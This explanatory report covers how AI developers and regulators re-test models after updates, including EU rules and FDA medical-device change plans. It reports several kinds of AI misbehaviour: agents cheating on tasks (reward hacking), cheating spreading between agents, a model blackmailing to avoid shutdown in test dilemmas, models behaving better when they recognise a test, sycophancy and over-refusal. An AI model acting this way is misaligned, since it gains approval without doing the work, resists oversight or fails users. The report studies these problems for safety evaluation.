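When failures are rare, even small errors in grading can distort the measured failure rate. Suppose an automatic grader catches every case of cheating but also wrongly flags 1% of honest runs. If an agent cheats in 0.8% of its runs, the grader would flag about 1.8% of them, and more than half of those flags would be false. Detecting a doubling of the true rate would then take about 5,300 runs of each version, instead of 2,900 with a perfect grader. Having people check every flagged run would remove most of the false flags, and would be practical because so few runs are flagged.

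Missed cases are harder to deal with, because nobody can read every run that the grader passed. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses a language model to look for cheating in its agent tests. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, researchers estimated how much this monitor misses by testing it on cheating that people had already found. AISI therefore treats the cheating rates it measures as minimums. The monitor probably misses more than this estimate suggests, as does any test measured on known faults.

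*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) builds opportunities to cheat into its tasks, so that a program can detect, without relying on judgement, when an agent takes one. This gives reliable counts for the planted opportunities, but does not measure cheating that the designer did not anticipate.

A low rate for an agent working alone may also mislead a customer who uses many agents together. If each of 256 independent agents has a 0.8% chance of cheating, there is an 87% chance that at least one will cheat, and others may copy it. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested six leading models and found that agents that rarely cheated alone did so 94% of the time after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. Vaid's tasks differed from Gray Swan's,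 so these rates don't show what GPT-6.2 Astra would do in a team, but they are a good reason to test an update in teams if customers will use it that way.

### Training that improves the test score and little else

A test becomes less informative once a developer has trained the model to do well on it. Anthropic found a clear example with a test that puts Claude in fictional ethical dilemmas, such as whether to blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, tried several ways of reducing Claude Sonnet 4's misbehaviour in these dilemmas:

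| Additional training | Amount of text | Misbehaviour on the test |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the AI behaves well | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the AI also explains its values | About 30 million tokens | 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind | 85 million tokens | About 1% |
| Advice to people who face dilemmas of their own | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

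Training on dilemmas similar to those in the test improved the test score but did not reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits. Kutasov and colleagues call such training risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without making the model much safer. Training on examples in which the AI only gave advice and faced no dilemma itself achieved the same test score with about a twenty-eighth as much text. It also led to better results in an older version of Anthropic's broader safety assessment.

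Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model, showed the same problem. Anthropic had trained it on dilemmas like those in the test, and it almost never resorted to blackmail. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5.

A later update could make the model less safe in general while its score on the familiar dilemmas stays near zero, leaving the developer without a warning. The developer therefore needs some tests that it never trains on or uses to choose training data. Gray Swan similarly keeps its test items private so that they do not end up in training data. Even a private test slowly becomes less useful if a developer keeps choosing whichever model version scores best on it.

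Training on a known failure can still be sensible. Kutasov and colleagues recommend it for narrow problems, such as a particular trick for getting round a model's safeguards. The test then covers nearly all of the problem, so a better score means that the developer has fixed most of it. Blackmail in a fictional office, by contrast, matters mainly as a sign of how the model might behave elsewhere.

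### Models that recognise tests

Models may also behave better because they recognise that they are being tested. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5, Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 5 sometimes say so. It withheld full results for Haiku 4.5 on one set of extreme scenarios because the model had often remarked that they were tests, and Anthropic suspected that it recognised them at other times without saying so (quoted in Willison, 2025). Sonnet 5 remarked that it was being tested significantly more often than earlier models did, though Anthropic found only modest effects on its behaviour.

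Test recognition is a particular problem when a developer compares two versions. Suppose an agent cheats in 10% of ordinary runs but only 2% of runs it recognises as tests. If the old version recognises 20% of tests, its measured cheating rate is $0.8 \times 10\% + 0.2 \times 2\% = 8.4\%$. If an update doubles the ordinary rate to 20% but the new version recognises 70% of tests, its measured rate is $0.3 \times 20\% + 0.7 \times 2\% = 7.4\%$. The test shows a slight improvement even though the agent cheats twice as often in real use.

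A developer should report how often each version seemed to recognise that it was being tested, and distrust an improvement if the newer version did so much more often. Evaluators also examine the model's internal activity for signs that it distinguishes tests from real use, make tests more like real work, and compare the results with how the model behaves after release. These measures can't rule out the problem, because a model can recognise a test without leaving an obvious sign.

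### Refusal of harmless requests

A model can avoid nearly all dangerous answers by refusing almost everything, but refusing harmless requests, known as over-refusal, makes it less useful. *OPIUM* (2026) strengthened refusal in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, by adding a fixed pattern to its internal calculations. The share of harmful requests that the model obeyed fell from 32.5% to 14.1%, but the share of harmless requests that it answered in full also fell, from 56.3% to 38.4%. A developer that tested only harmful requests would have counted this change as a success.

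The researchers' own method raised the rate of full answers to harmless requests to 61.3%, but the model then complied with 27.5% of harmful ones. Both results were still better than the original model's, though much of the protection achieved by the simple method was lost.

Other safety checks need a counterpart for the same reason. Each pair below consists of a fault and the opposite fault that a crude remedy would cause:

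| Safety check | Its counterpart |
|---|---|
| Does the model refuse dangerous requests? | Does it answer harmless ones on similar subjects? |
| Does it avoid flattering the user? | Does it avoid needless discouragement? |
| Does it avoid inventing facts? | Does it still answer when it knows? |
| Does the agent avoid cheating? | Does it still finish tasks that it can do honestly? |

Anthropic found Sonnet 5 markedly less sycophantic than Sonnet 4.6, but slightly more likely to give "wet blanket" answers that were too discouraging, dismissive or moralising.

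The choice of harmless requests can change the result a lot. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026), an audit of both kinds of error, compared two established tests of over-refusal, OR-Bench and XSTest. Several models refused far more often on XSTest, which includes innocent questions with alarming words, such as how to "kill" a Python process (stop a running program). A developer that used only OR-Bench might have missed this sensitivity to single words.

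Some older tests have also become too easy. In *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026), six models scored close to the best possible result on the classic over-refusal tests. Such tests can still reveal a sudden collapse in helpfulness, but to detect a small shift towards refusal, a developer needs borderline requests that the current version sometimes answers and sometimes refuses.

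Judges agree more on whether a model has refused than on whether it has done harm. In the audit, two automatic judges' results had a correlation of 0.990 on over-refusal, but only 0.356 on harmful compliance for borderline answers, partly because researchers have no common definition of harmful compliance. A developer should therefore have the same judges grade both versions, and ask people to read the borderline answers before deciding that the update made the model more dangerous.

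## When company policies and European rules require a new safety assessment

Testing a model for severe risks, such as the ability to help someone make a biological weapon, can involve expert attackers, outside evaluators and laboratory studies. No developer can repeat all of this after every update, so the largest companies have set out in writing when they will. A new assessment can be due after an event, such as a large gain in ability, or after a set period.

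METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea of such policies in 2023. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, published by METR, lists twelve companies that have adopted one. The policies are voluntary and cover only the most severe harms. OpenAI, for example, counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or does hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Neither the flattering version of GPT-4o nor the declines in Claude Code would have met that threshold. The tests also mainly check whether a model has become better at something dangerous, whereas most of the regressions described so far made a model worse at something useful. Still, the policies address which updates need a new test and which old results still hold, and any screening programme faces both questions.

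### What the three companies require

Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. Version 3.4 of the policy took effect on 8 July 2026 and was still current when Anthropic (2026) updated its policy page on 2 December. Each Risk Report covers every model that is public on a chosen "coverage date", up to 30 days before publication, and any internal model that poses significantly greater risks than those in earlier reports. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* points out that Risk Reports overlap with system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models, but also assess the overall level of risk.

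A new release does not require Anthropic to publish a Risk Report, but the company must publish a separate analysis between reports if the model is "significantly more capable" than all those whose risks it has already analysed in public. It must also publish one within 30 days of finding that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of severe misalignment or automated research. The policy sets no numerical threshold for "significantly". The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, decide whether an assessment is adequate. They need approval from the board and from the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, only if their case rests largely on the risks that other companies' models already pose.

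About seven months can pass before a Risk Report has to cover a minor release. This happens if Anthropic releases the model the day after a report's coverage date, publishes that report 30 days later, and takes the full six months to publish the next one. A system card may fill part of the gap.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has no such deadline. It applies to any new or updated deployment with a "plausible chance" of reaching a dangerous level of capability that OpenAI's existing safeguards do not address. Examples include every frontier model that OpenAI plans to release, a significant change in how people can use an existing model, and an incremental update with an unexpectedly large gain in capability. If it is unclear whether a model is covered, a group of senior staff called the Safety Advisory Group decides. The group also recommends how to respond to the assessment results,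 and OpenAI's leadership can accept or reject its advice.

The tests have two stages, like medical screening. Every covered model goes through automated "scalable evaluations", each with a score that indicates a possible problem. If the results leave doubt, the group can ask for a "deep dive", such as testing by human experts or an outside laboratory. OpenAI adopted this system partly because it was releasing models more often. It also promised periodic deep dives to check that the automated tests were still reliable.

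The rule for incremental updates is the weak point. OpenAI has to measure an update to learn whether it has brought an unexpected gain in capability, but the framework requires the automated tests only for models it already covers. Unless OpenAI runs some quick test on every update anyway, it depends on someone noticing the gain by other means.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) also defines capability levels at which a model could do severe harm. Under the September 2025 version, Google DeepMind assessed a new frontier model before its first release, and a later version only if it had meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance. Version 3.1, published in April 2026, restructured the part on risk management and added one on governance. An outside commentary, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, calls the new version an improvement overall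 but the governance part thin, because the company still relies on its own judgement with little accountability to outsiders.

### Why companies gave up fixed amounts of computing power

The first policies had more exact triggers, based on "effective compute". This measure converts any improvement in a pretrained model into the extra computing power that would have produced the same improvement. If better methods make a model perform as well as if it had been trained with four times the computing power, its effective compute has risen fourfold, even if the actual computing power has not changed.

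OpenAI's first framework, from December 2023, called for new tests whenever effective compute more than doubled. Anthropic's first policy set the limit at a fourfold increase or three months, and Google DeepMind in May 2024 aimed for a sixfold increase or three months of fine-tuning. If effective compute grows by a factor of $g$ a year, a rule that triggers at a factor of $k$ calls for a test every

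$$\text{months between tests} = 12 \times \frac{\ln k}{\ln g}$$

With tenfold growth a year, OpenAI's rule would have required a test about every 3.6 months, Anthropic's every 7.2 and Google DeepMind's every 9.3. With fourfold growth, the intervals would have been 6, 12 and 15.5 months.

Effective compute did not capture fine-tuning, better prompts or new tools, all of which can make a finished model more capable, so Anthropic and Google DeepMind added a limit in months. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) explains that the company counted calendar time because it had no measure of how much these improvements contributed. The count started from the last fully assessed version, so several small updates could together require a new assessment.

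A longer interval between full assessments also required a larger safety margin. Anthropic had to show that a model was far enough below each dangerous level, and to forecast informally how much its results might improve before the next full assessment. A model that was safely below a level in January but likely to cross it by May could therefore pass under a three-month interval and fail under a six-month one.

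In October 2024 Anthropic doubled its calendar limit from three months to six. One reason was that it had finished its latest round of tests three days late. Anthropic (2026) explains in its record of policy changes that the delay had allowed better testing. The more important reason was that the three-month schedule had made teams run frequent tests instead of making the tests more thorough. Some of the tests had left out basic techniques for getting a model's best performance, such as letting it reason step by step. Such omissions can make a test underestimate a model, and repeating the test every three months does not make it more sensitive.

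The capability thresholds then became harder to use as well. In February 2026 Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed one of its thresholds for automated AI research, but admitted that ruling this out was becoming harder and was more subjective than it would like. Later that month it replaced the whole scheme with regular Risk Reports, which cover all its public models together. In 2025 OpenAI had dropped its rule based on computing power. By then, advances in reasoning could give a model new abilities without as much extra training, so computing power had become a poorer guide to when a test was due.

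### The European Code of Practice

The European Union's AI Act imposes extra duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models, which the law describes as posing "systemic risk". The Code of Practice of July 2025 sets out one way to meet those duties. Signing it is voluntary, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have signed. The Act's duties also apply to developers that haven't.

Under the Code, the developer runs light evaluations throughout a model's life and full ones occasionally. It chooses the trigger points for the light evaluations, which it may define by time, computing power, stage of development, the number of people with access, or other criteria. It also monitors the model after release and takes account of serious incidents. A worrying result can lead to a broader investigation or a full assessment.

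A full assessment is compulsory before the model first goes on the market. After that, Measure 7.6 of the Code determines when the developer must do another and update its Model Report, the document in which it explains to the European Commission's AI Office why the risks are acceptable. The main condition is that the developer has reasonable grounds to believe that this explanation no longer holds. The Code gives four kinds of example:

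- The model's capabilities have changed materially, for instance through further post-training, new tools or more computing power for each answer.
- People use the model in materially different ways, or companies have built it into different systems.
- The model, or a similar one, has been involved in a serious incident or a near miss.
- New evidence or better test methods suggest that the earlier assessment was materially wrong.

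If a deliberate change to the model is the reason for a new assessment, the developer must finish the assessment before releasing the change. In the other cases, the developer has a "reasonable" time to finish it.

Measure 7.6 also requires the developer to send the AI Office an updated report on each of its most capable models on the market at least every six months. The developer can skip the update if the model has not changed since the last report, if it will release a more capable model within a month, or if the model counts as "similarly safe or safer" than a suitable reference model for every systemic risk. Separately, the developer must review its whole safety framework at least every 12 months, and sooner if it has reason to think the framework is inadequate.

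The companies' own policies therefore do not describe everything they must do in Europe. Anthropic uses separate documents to cover legal requirements that go beyond its policy, and OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework in May to explain how its practices fit the Code and a similar Californian law.

| | What calls for a new assessment | Time limit | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
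| Anthropic, July 2026 | A significantly more capable public model, or a significantly riskier internal one | Risk Report every 3–6 months | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | A plausible chance of reaching a dangerous level that existing safeguards do not address | None | Leadership, on the Safety Advisory Group's advice |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 triggers | Meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance | None in months | Internal governance bodies |
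| EU Code, July 2025 | Reasonable grounds to think that the case for acceptable risk no longer holds | Every 6 months for the most capable models, with exceptions | The developer, with the AI Office able to intervene |

### One minor release under four sets of rules

Suppose a company released model 4.0 in January after a full assessment, which placed it below every dangerous level. The company wants to release 4.1 on 1 May. It has the same pre-training as 4.0 and four more months of post-training. Its score has risen from 60% to 64% on a programming test and from 70% to 71% on a biology test, and it refuses dangerous requests as often as before.

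If the company followed Anthropic's current policy, it would probably decide that 4.1 is not significantly more capable. It could then release the model without a separate analysis and cover it in the next Risk Report. The same analysis might also cover 4.0, since the policy allows one analysis for similar models if Anthropic justifies the grouping. Under Anthropic's 2025 policy, four months of post-training would not have required a full assessment either. But if the company released 4.2 in July, six months of changes would have accumulated, and 4.2 would have needed a full assessment however small its own improvement.

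Under OpenAI's framework, 4.1 would have to go through all the automated tests if the company called it a new frontier model, but as an incremental update it would need them only if its gains were unexpectedly large. According to a footnote, a model that OpenAI has fine-tuned from one below the "High" level will ordinarily need no additional safety measures unless there is reason to believe that its capability has increased significantly. The Safety Advisory Group would settle any doubt, and a one-point gain in biology would give it little reason to ask for more.

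Careful people could likewise disagree about whether a four-point gain in programming is a "material increase in performance" under Google DeepMind's rule of September 2025.

Under the European rules, 4.1 does not automatically need the full assessment that a new model does. It has no new pre-training, and the Commission's guidelines treat a developer's later work on a model as part of the same model's life, so 4.1 counts as a changed version of 4.0. The company must decide whether the change undermines its case that the risks are acceptable. With these scores, it could reasonably conclude that the change does not, run its lighter evaluations and release 4.1 in May. But if the model is among the company's most capable, an updated report is due in July, six months after the last one, unless an exception applies.

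The result would be different if 4.1 could also think ten times as long about each question or operate laboratory equipment, because the January assessment would then be much weaker evidence about its safety. The Code mentions both computing power per answer and access to tools, and OpenAI's framework covers significant new features. A developer that checked only whether the weights had changed would miss both of these changes.

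### Whether a six-month deadline makes sense

Industry critics object that a fixed six-monthly report is not based on risk. They say developers must write a new report even for a model that has had a few harmless adjustments, using staff who could be examining a more dangerous system. Anthropic's experience in 2024 partly supports them, since its three-month schedule made the testing worse. But Anthropic responded by lengthening the interval to six months, which remains the outer limit for its Risk Reports. The Code also exempts unchanged models and does not require developers to repeat the parts of an assessment that are still valid.

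The main reply is that small changes add up. Suppose a company does a full assessment only when a new version scores at least five points higher than the previous one on a test of dangerous knowledge, and each update adds two points. After six updates, the score has risen by 12 points without a full assessment. GPT-4o's flattery also grew over more than one update.

The company could also solve this problem without a deadline, by comparing each version with the last one it had fully assessed. The third update would then trigger an assessment, because the total gain would be six points. Anthropic's 2025 policy worked this way. Its current policy compares a new model with all the models whose risks it has publicly analysed, including in system cards, so the comparison can move forward with every release that gets such an analysis. Whether that matters depends on how thoroughly each system card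 analyses the risks.

But even a good baseline covers only what the chosen test measures, and some risks grow while the model stays the same, because other people may find better ways to prompt it or build more powerful tools around it. OpenAI therefore treats the result of any one-time test as a lower bound on what a model can do. This makes the Code's exemption for unchanged models questionable, although under the Code's fourth example, a developer that knew its old tests had become inadequate would still need to do a new assessment.

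A deadline also applies whether or not the developer considers an update minor, a judgement OpenAI got wrong with the update that made GPT-4o flatter users. A company that wants to release a product has an interest in deciding that the update is minor. Triggers based on measured changes in behaviour, such as those Abraham and Bucknall propose, would reduce this reliance on judgement but not remove it.

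Having both kinds of rule is sensible, with the deadline as a backstop. The company in the earlier example, which can produce a new version every five hours, could produce nearly 900 in six months. Almost all the protection would have to come from quick tests on each version, and the six-monthly assessment would mainly show whether those tests had missed a gradual change. The right interval depends on what a test costs and how much harm a delay could do, but none of the four sets of rules includes a calculation of either.

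### Which old results still hold

Developers rarely start an assessment from scratch. OpenAI expects most releases to need few new safeguards and little new safeguard testing beyond what it did for earlier releases. The Code also lets developers reuse whatever is still appropriate. This saves a great deal of work, but reusing a result assumes that the update did not affect what the old test measured.

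The assumption is safer for some results than for others. If an update only makes a model's tone more formal, its knowledge of virology has probably not improved much. Its willingness to deceive may still have changed, because side effects like those of the insecure-code training can appear without any gain in capability that the developer would notice. OpenAI's footnote on fine-tuned models is therefore reasonable for the risk that a criminal gets expert help, but weaker for the risk that the model itself misbehaves. OpenAI also runs its capability tests on versions that almost never refuse, to measure what a determined attacker could get out of the model. These tests cannot detect an update that weakens refusals, so the developer has to retest its safeguards separately.

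OpenAI's November 2025 safety addendum for GPT-5.1 is an example of a short assessment for a minor release. OpenAI published new results on forbidden content and attempts to get round the model's safeguards, and added tests on mental health and emotional reliance. For biological and chemical risks, it kept GPT-5's "High" classification and the accompanying safeguards. For cyberattacks and AI self-improvement, it tested nearly finished versions and concluded that the new models had no plausible chance of reaching "High". Keeping a low classification, as OpenAI did after these tests, is riskier than keeping a high one, which leaves strict safeguards in place.

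Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, combines old and new evidence more openly. A central claim is that the models it covers are very unlikely to have a severe and pervasive hidden misalignment. Two of the four supporting arguments draw on experience with earlier Anthropic models and on experiments with deliberately bad training. The other two concern the training of the covered models and Anthropic's assessment of their behaviour. Anthropic rates each argument on its own as making such a problem "unlikely" or only "somewhat unlikely", so the stronger conclusion depends on combining them. The combination supports that conclusion less if the arguments share a weakness. For example, if both the old and the new models recognised tests and behaved better during them, the old results would repeat the error in the new ones instead of correcting it. Anthropic lists this possibility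 among the report's limitations.

The same report concentrates on two models, Mythos 5 and one called only "Model 2". It discusses misalignment for nearly 60 pages, and only about one of those pages covers the other models. This is reasonable if the other models are less capable and resemble models that Anthropic has already examined. For a minor release, however, a regular report may contain only a paragraph explaining why the earlier analysis still applies.

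### How a small test can make a model look "similarly safe"

The Code's most detailed rule on reusing results relaxes some requirements for "similarly safe or safer" models. The new version is compared with a reference model, which has normally been through a full assessment itself and which the developer must know well. The new version must bring no materially different risks, and must score no higher than the reference model on suitable light benchmarks of dangerous capabilities, apart from a negligible margin of error. There must also be no known difference between the two models that could foreseeably increase the risk. If the new version qualifies, the developer can avoid the six-monthly update and the requirement for independent outside evaluators.

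A small test can easily miss a real rise in accuracy, so the margin of error needs careful treatment. If each version answered a separate random sample of 500 biology questions, a rise from 70% to 73% would fail to reach statistical significance about four times out of five. If a developer took "no significant difference" to mean "no difference", using a less sensitive test would make it easier to avoid a new safety assessment.

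The developer should instead have to show that any increase is smaller than some stated amount. Suppose it wants to be 95% confident that the score has not risen by two points or more, and wants an 80% chance of showing this if the two versions are in fact equal. The number of questions for each version is roughly

$$n = \frac{(1.645 + 0.84)^2 \times 2 \times 0.7 \times 0.3}{0.02^2} \approx 6{,}500$$

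where 1.645 is the value for 95% confidence in one direction. Giving both versions the same questions would reduce the number considerably. The Code does not say how many points are negligible, so the AI Office will have to decide what it accepts.

### Since enforcement began

The Commission gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026. It can request information, evaluate models itself and impose fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Companies send Model Reports to the AI Office, not to the public, so outsiders cannot count how many updates the Office has received or how often a company has relied on the "similarly safe or safer" exception. This makes it hard for them to judge whether the European system is working well.

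The clearest public case since then involved OpenAI's own threshold for cyberattack capability. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, dated 18 August, disclosed preliminary evidence that the company's unreleased model Astra might have reached the "Critical" level. OpenAI collected more evidence, ran additional evaluations and announced in *Path to Astra* on 1 September that the model met the threshold. With the right tools, Astra could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. It was the first OpenAI model designated Critical, which requires stronger safeguards.

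The sequence resembles a screening test followed by a confirmatory one, and it happened before release, when it could do the most good. But Astra was a major new model with a very large gain in ability, so it obviously needed a full assessment. The case is therefore weak evidence that the same framework would catch a gradual change over several minor updates.

OpenAI is also rewriting the framework, which it decided to do after Astra approached the threshold (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). On 1 September it was still judging Astra by the April 2025 version. Constantin also reports that OpenAI's new monitoring adds a computing overhead of about 20%. Such monitoring can reveal dangerous behaviour between assessments, whatever the size of the last update, but only if the model shows that behaviour while it is being monitored.

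## Medical software approved together with its future updates

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, can approve the rules for an update before the update exists. A company that makes AI software for doctors, such as a program that reads scans, submits a plan for future changes along with the software. If the FDA authorises both, the company can release updates that follow the plan without applying again. The plan states how the company will test each update and what result the update must reach. OpenAI described no such pass mark for the chat-quality tests and A/B tests it ran on GPT-4o in April 2025, so its managers had to decide what the results meant after seeing them.

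### The three parts of a plan

A manufacturer normally needs new authorisation for any change that could significantly affect a medical device's safety or effectiveness. Each application takes time and money, so a company that could improve its software every few months has a reason to leave an old version in use. Section 515C of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which Congress added in December 2022, lets the FDA authorise a "predetermined change control plan" along with a device. Changes that follow the plan need no further application.

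The FDA explained what a plan for AI software should contain in *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), which it replaced with an August 2025 edition. Brown and Szewczyk (2025), in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, describe the three parts of a plan in the current edition:

- The description of modifications lists the specific changes the manufacturer intends to make and how often. It also states whether the software will make them automatically and whether every copy of the device will get the same change.
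- The modification protocol covers the data, retraining, tests and pass marks for each change. It also explains how the manufacturer will release the update, inform users, monitor the results and, if necessary, roll back.
- The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of each change alone and of all the changes together.

Two of these requirements address mistakes that AI developers have made. An impact assessment must cover the combined effect of the changes, because changes can each look beneficial separately, as the April 2025 changes to GPT-4o did. The protocol must also include a check that an update has not worsened anything it was meant to leave unchanged. OpenAI made this kind of mistake when it accidentally lowered the "Extended" reasoning level.

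Although the guidance is only advice, a manufacturer must follow its plan once the FDA has authorised it. If the manufacturer departs from the plan, selling the device may become illegal, and the FDA can seize the product or seek a court order.

Planned changes must also stay within the device's intended use. In one of the FDA's hypothetical examples, software monitors intensive-care patients and sounds an alarm when their condition becomes unstable. The plan lets the manufacturer retrain the model to reduce false alarms, as long as sensitivity stays within a set margin of the original version's. If the retrained model can also predict instability before it begins, the manufacturer needs a new application to advertise this ability, because the plan contains no method for testing predictions.

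### An update to Fibresolve

Fibresolve analyses chest CT scans to help doctors recognise idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. The FDA authorised it in 2024 with a change plan. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) describes an update made under that plan. Version 1 used only the scan. Version 2 adds a second model that also uses the patient's age, sex and lung capacity, and it combines the two models' results. If any of those three patient details is missing, the program uses version 1 alone.

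IMVARIA, the manufacturer, tested both versions on the same 300 patients from two American medical centres, none of whom were in the training data. Specialists had already agreed on each patient's diagnosis, using lung tissue from surgery in 95% of cases. IPF was the diagnosis for 83 patients.

| | Version 1 | Version 2 | Pass marks for version 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 41.0% (34 of 83) | 44.6% (37 of 83) | Significantly above 30%, and less than 10 points below version 1 |
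| Specificity | 86.6% (188 of 217) | 88.0% (191 of 217) | Significantly above 80%, and less than 10 points below version 1 |

The comparison with version 1 had to allow for chance. It was not enough for the measured fall to be under 10 points. The whole plausible range had to stay within the margin:

$$\text{lower confidence limit of (version 2} - \text{version 1)} > -10 \text{ points}$$

For sensitivity, the difference was +3.6 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.2 to +9.1, so version 2 passed easily.

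Under the FDA's 2024 text, if an update fails its test, the manufacturer must record the failure and not release the update. Doctors would then have continued to use version 1. The manufacturer may repeat the test only if it finds that the failure had a cause unrelated to the plan. This limit on retesting matters because a bad update can pass by luck. If it has a 20% chance of passing each time, three independent attempts give it a 49% chance of passing at least once ($1 - 0.8^3$).

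### How strict the pass marks were

The 10-point margin was generous. On its own, it would probably have let version 2 find four fewer IPF patients than version 1, a loss of about 12%. IMVARIA based the margin on the lower end of the confidence interval for version 1's results. For sensitivity this was 31%, 10 points below the measured 41%. This method gives smaller studies an easier pass mark, because their confidence intervals are wider. It would make more sense to base the margin on how much harm the extra missed diagnoses would do.

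The requirement to beat 30% was stricter. If IMVARIA used the usual 5% significance level, version 2 had to find at least 33 of the 83 patients, only one fewer than version 1 found. A fixed minimum also limits how far performance can fall through many small declines. The FDA's recommendation to compare each update with both the original device and the previous version does the same.

The test showed that version 2 was not much worse than version 1, but it did not establish that it was better. The versions disagreed on only 10 patients, and the published totals imply that version 2 was right about eight of them and version 1 about two. If the versions were equally accurate, a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 11% of the time. The researchers' own significance test found no difference, apparently because it compared how many patients each version flagged, which was 63 for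 both.

IMVARIA employees took part in the study. The test reused the 300 patients from version 1's original trial, which made the comparison more precise. But if IMVARIA keeps choosing updates that do well on these patients, good results on them will gradually become weaker evidence of how the software performs on other patients. The FDA asks manufacturers how they will prevent this.

### How many devices have plans

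*Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* found that 28 of the 168 AI-enabled devices the FDA authorised in 2024 (16.7%) had predetermined change control plans (PCCPs). Fifteen of the 28 were in radiology. By mid-2025, the FDA had authorised more than 1,247 AI-enabled devices in total, according to *Scaling medical device regulatory science using large language models*. PCCPs may spread to other countries too. RAPS's *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs* reports that an international forum of regulators has finalised a document on how to adopt them.

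Judging how well the plans work would require knowing how many updates manufacturers tested, how many failed, and how patients fared after the rest were released. A count of the plans does not include this information. Fibresolve's success was published, but manufacturers have less reason to publish failures. Only 77 of the FDA's 168 public summaries gave the sex or race of the patients studied, so outsiders often cannot tell whether those patients resemble the people doctors use the device on.

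The rules on monitoring are looser than those on testing before release. The FDA expects manufacturers to track safety and performance, but the 2024 text let them explain why a device needed no special plan to monitor its performance in real use. *From Bench to Bedside* describes 2025 draft guidance that discusses how to detect data drift, a change in the patients or scans that a device encounters. Drift can make a device less accurate without any update, for example after a hospital buys new scanners.

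### What general-purpose developers could adopt

A developer of a general-purpose model could set its pass marks in advance without waiting for a regulator to require it. A new version usually does better on some tests and worse on others, so people who want to release it can nearly always justify doing so after seeing the results. For example, Anthropic accepted a slight loss shown in its tests when it lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort, and later regretted it. If it had first set a limit on the loss it would accept on the hardest tasks, it would at least have had to measure that loss separately.

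A fixed pass mark doesn't help if it applies to the wrong measure. The version of GPT-4o that flattered users would probably have passed any mark based on their approval. A developer can also set the mark too low, or change it when an important release fails. Publishing the mark beforehand would make such a change visible.

Other parts of the FDA's approach depend on a narrow intended use. Fibresolve answers one question about one kind of scan, so IMVARIA could collect a reasonable sample of the patients it would be used on. ChatGPT's users ask about nearly everything, and no list of planned changes could cover all the ways new training might affect its answers. In the insecure-code experiments, training models to write insecure code also changed their answers to questions unrelated to code.

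Fibresolve's test also had a known correct answer for every patient. Some tests of general-purpose models do too, such as those that check whether a program runs or whether the model refuses a clearly forbidden request. But no physical test like a biopsy can settle whether a reply was too flattering. Human judges can rate it, though a pass mark based on their ratings is only as reliable as their agreement with one another.

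The FDA's method therefore suits many business customers better than it suits the developers of the models they use. An insurer that uses a model only to sort claims has a narrow purpose and can have experts label a few thousand old claims. Before it sees a new version's results, it can decide how many additional errors it would tolerate.

### Medical products built on general-purpose models

When a company builds a medical product on someone else's model, both the company and the model's developer can make changes that affect the product. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* points out that the developer's changes can alter the product's behaviour without any visible change in its code. The company could use a fixed snapshot of the model and list each move to a new one as a planned change. But if the new snapshot fails, the company can keep the old one only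 until the developer retires it. It would then need another model that had already passed, or would have to withdraw the product.

Morgan Lewis' *Key Takeaways from the AI Trends in Medical Devices Panel* (2025) reports that the FDA is open to considering changes based on generative AI under these plans. In August 2026 the FDA (2026) asked for public comment on how to regulate generative AI devices more broadly. Katten's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach* explains that the agency's discussion paper suggests a "competency assessment" similar to the training of doctors. The device would first be tested on benchmarks, and its performance would then be confirmed in clinical use. This might suit a product that gives open-ended answers, because its evaluators can't list every situation it will face, just as medical schools can't list every case their students will see.

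The paper also raises the possibility of monitoring the underlying model as well as the manufacturer's own model. Developers of underlying models could file information about them with the FDA, but a filing would not authorise the model for any medical use. Device makers would still have to show that their products were safe, according to Applied Clinical Trials (2026). Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) notes that the paper proposes no policy changes, and RAPS's *GenAI* reports that the paper has drawn more than 500 comments with widely differing advice.

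### Systems that learn while people use them

A developer can apply a pass mark only to a version that stays the same long enough to test. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) argues that future models may keep changing after release. Developers now train a model, freeze its weights, test it and release it. With continual learning, the weights would keep changing in response to users, so a month after the test people would be using a different model. A chatbot that remembers a user's name is not learning in this sense, because it looks up stored text without changing its weights.

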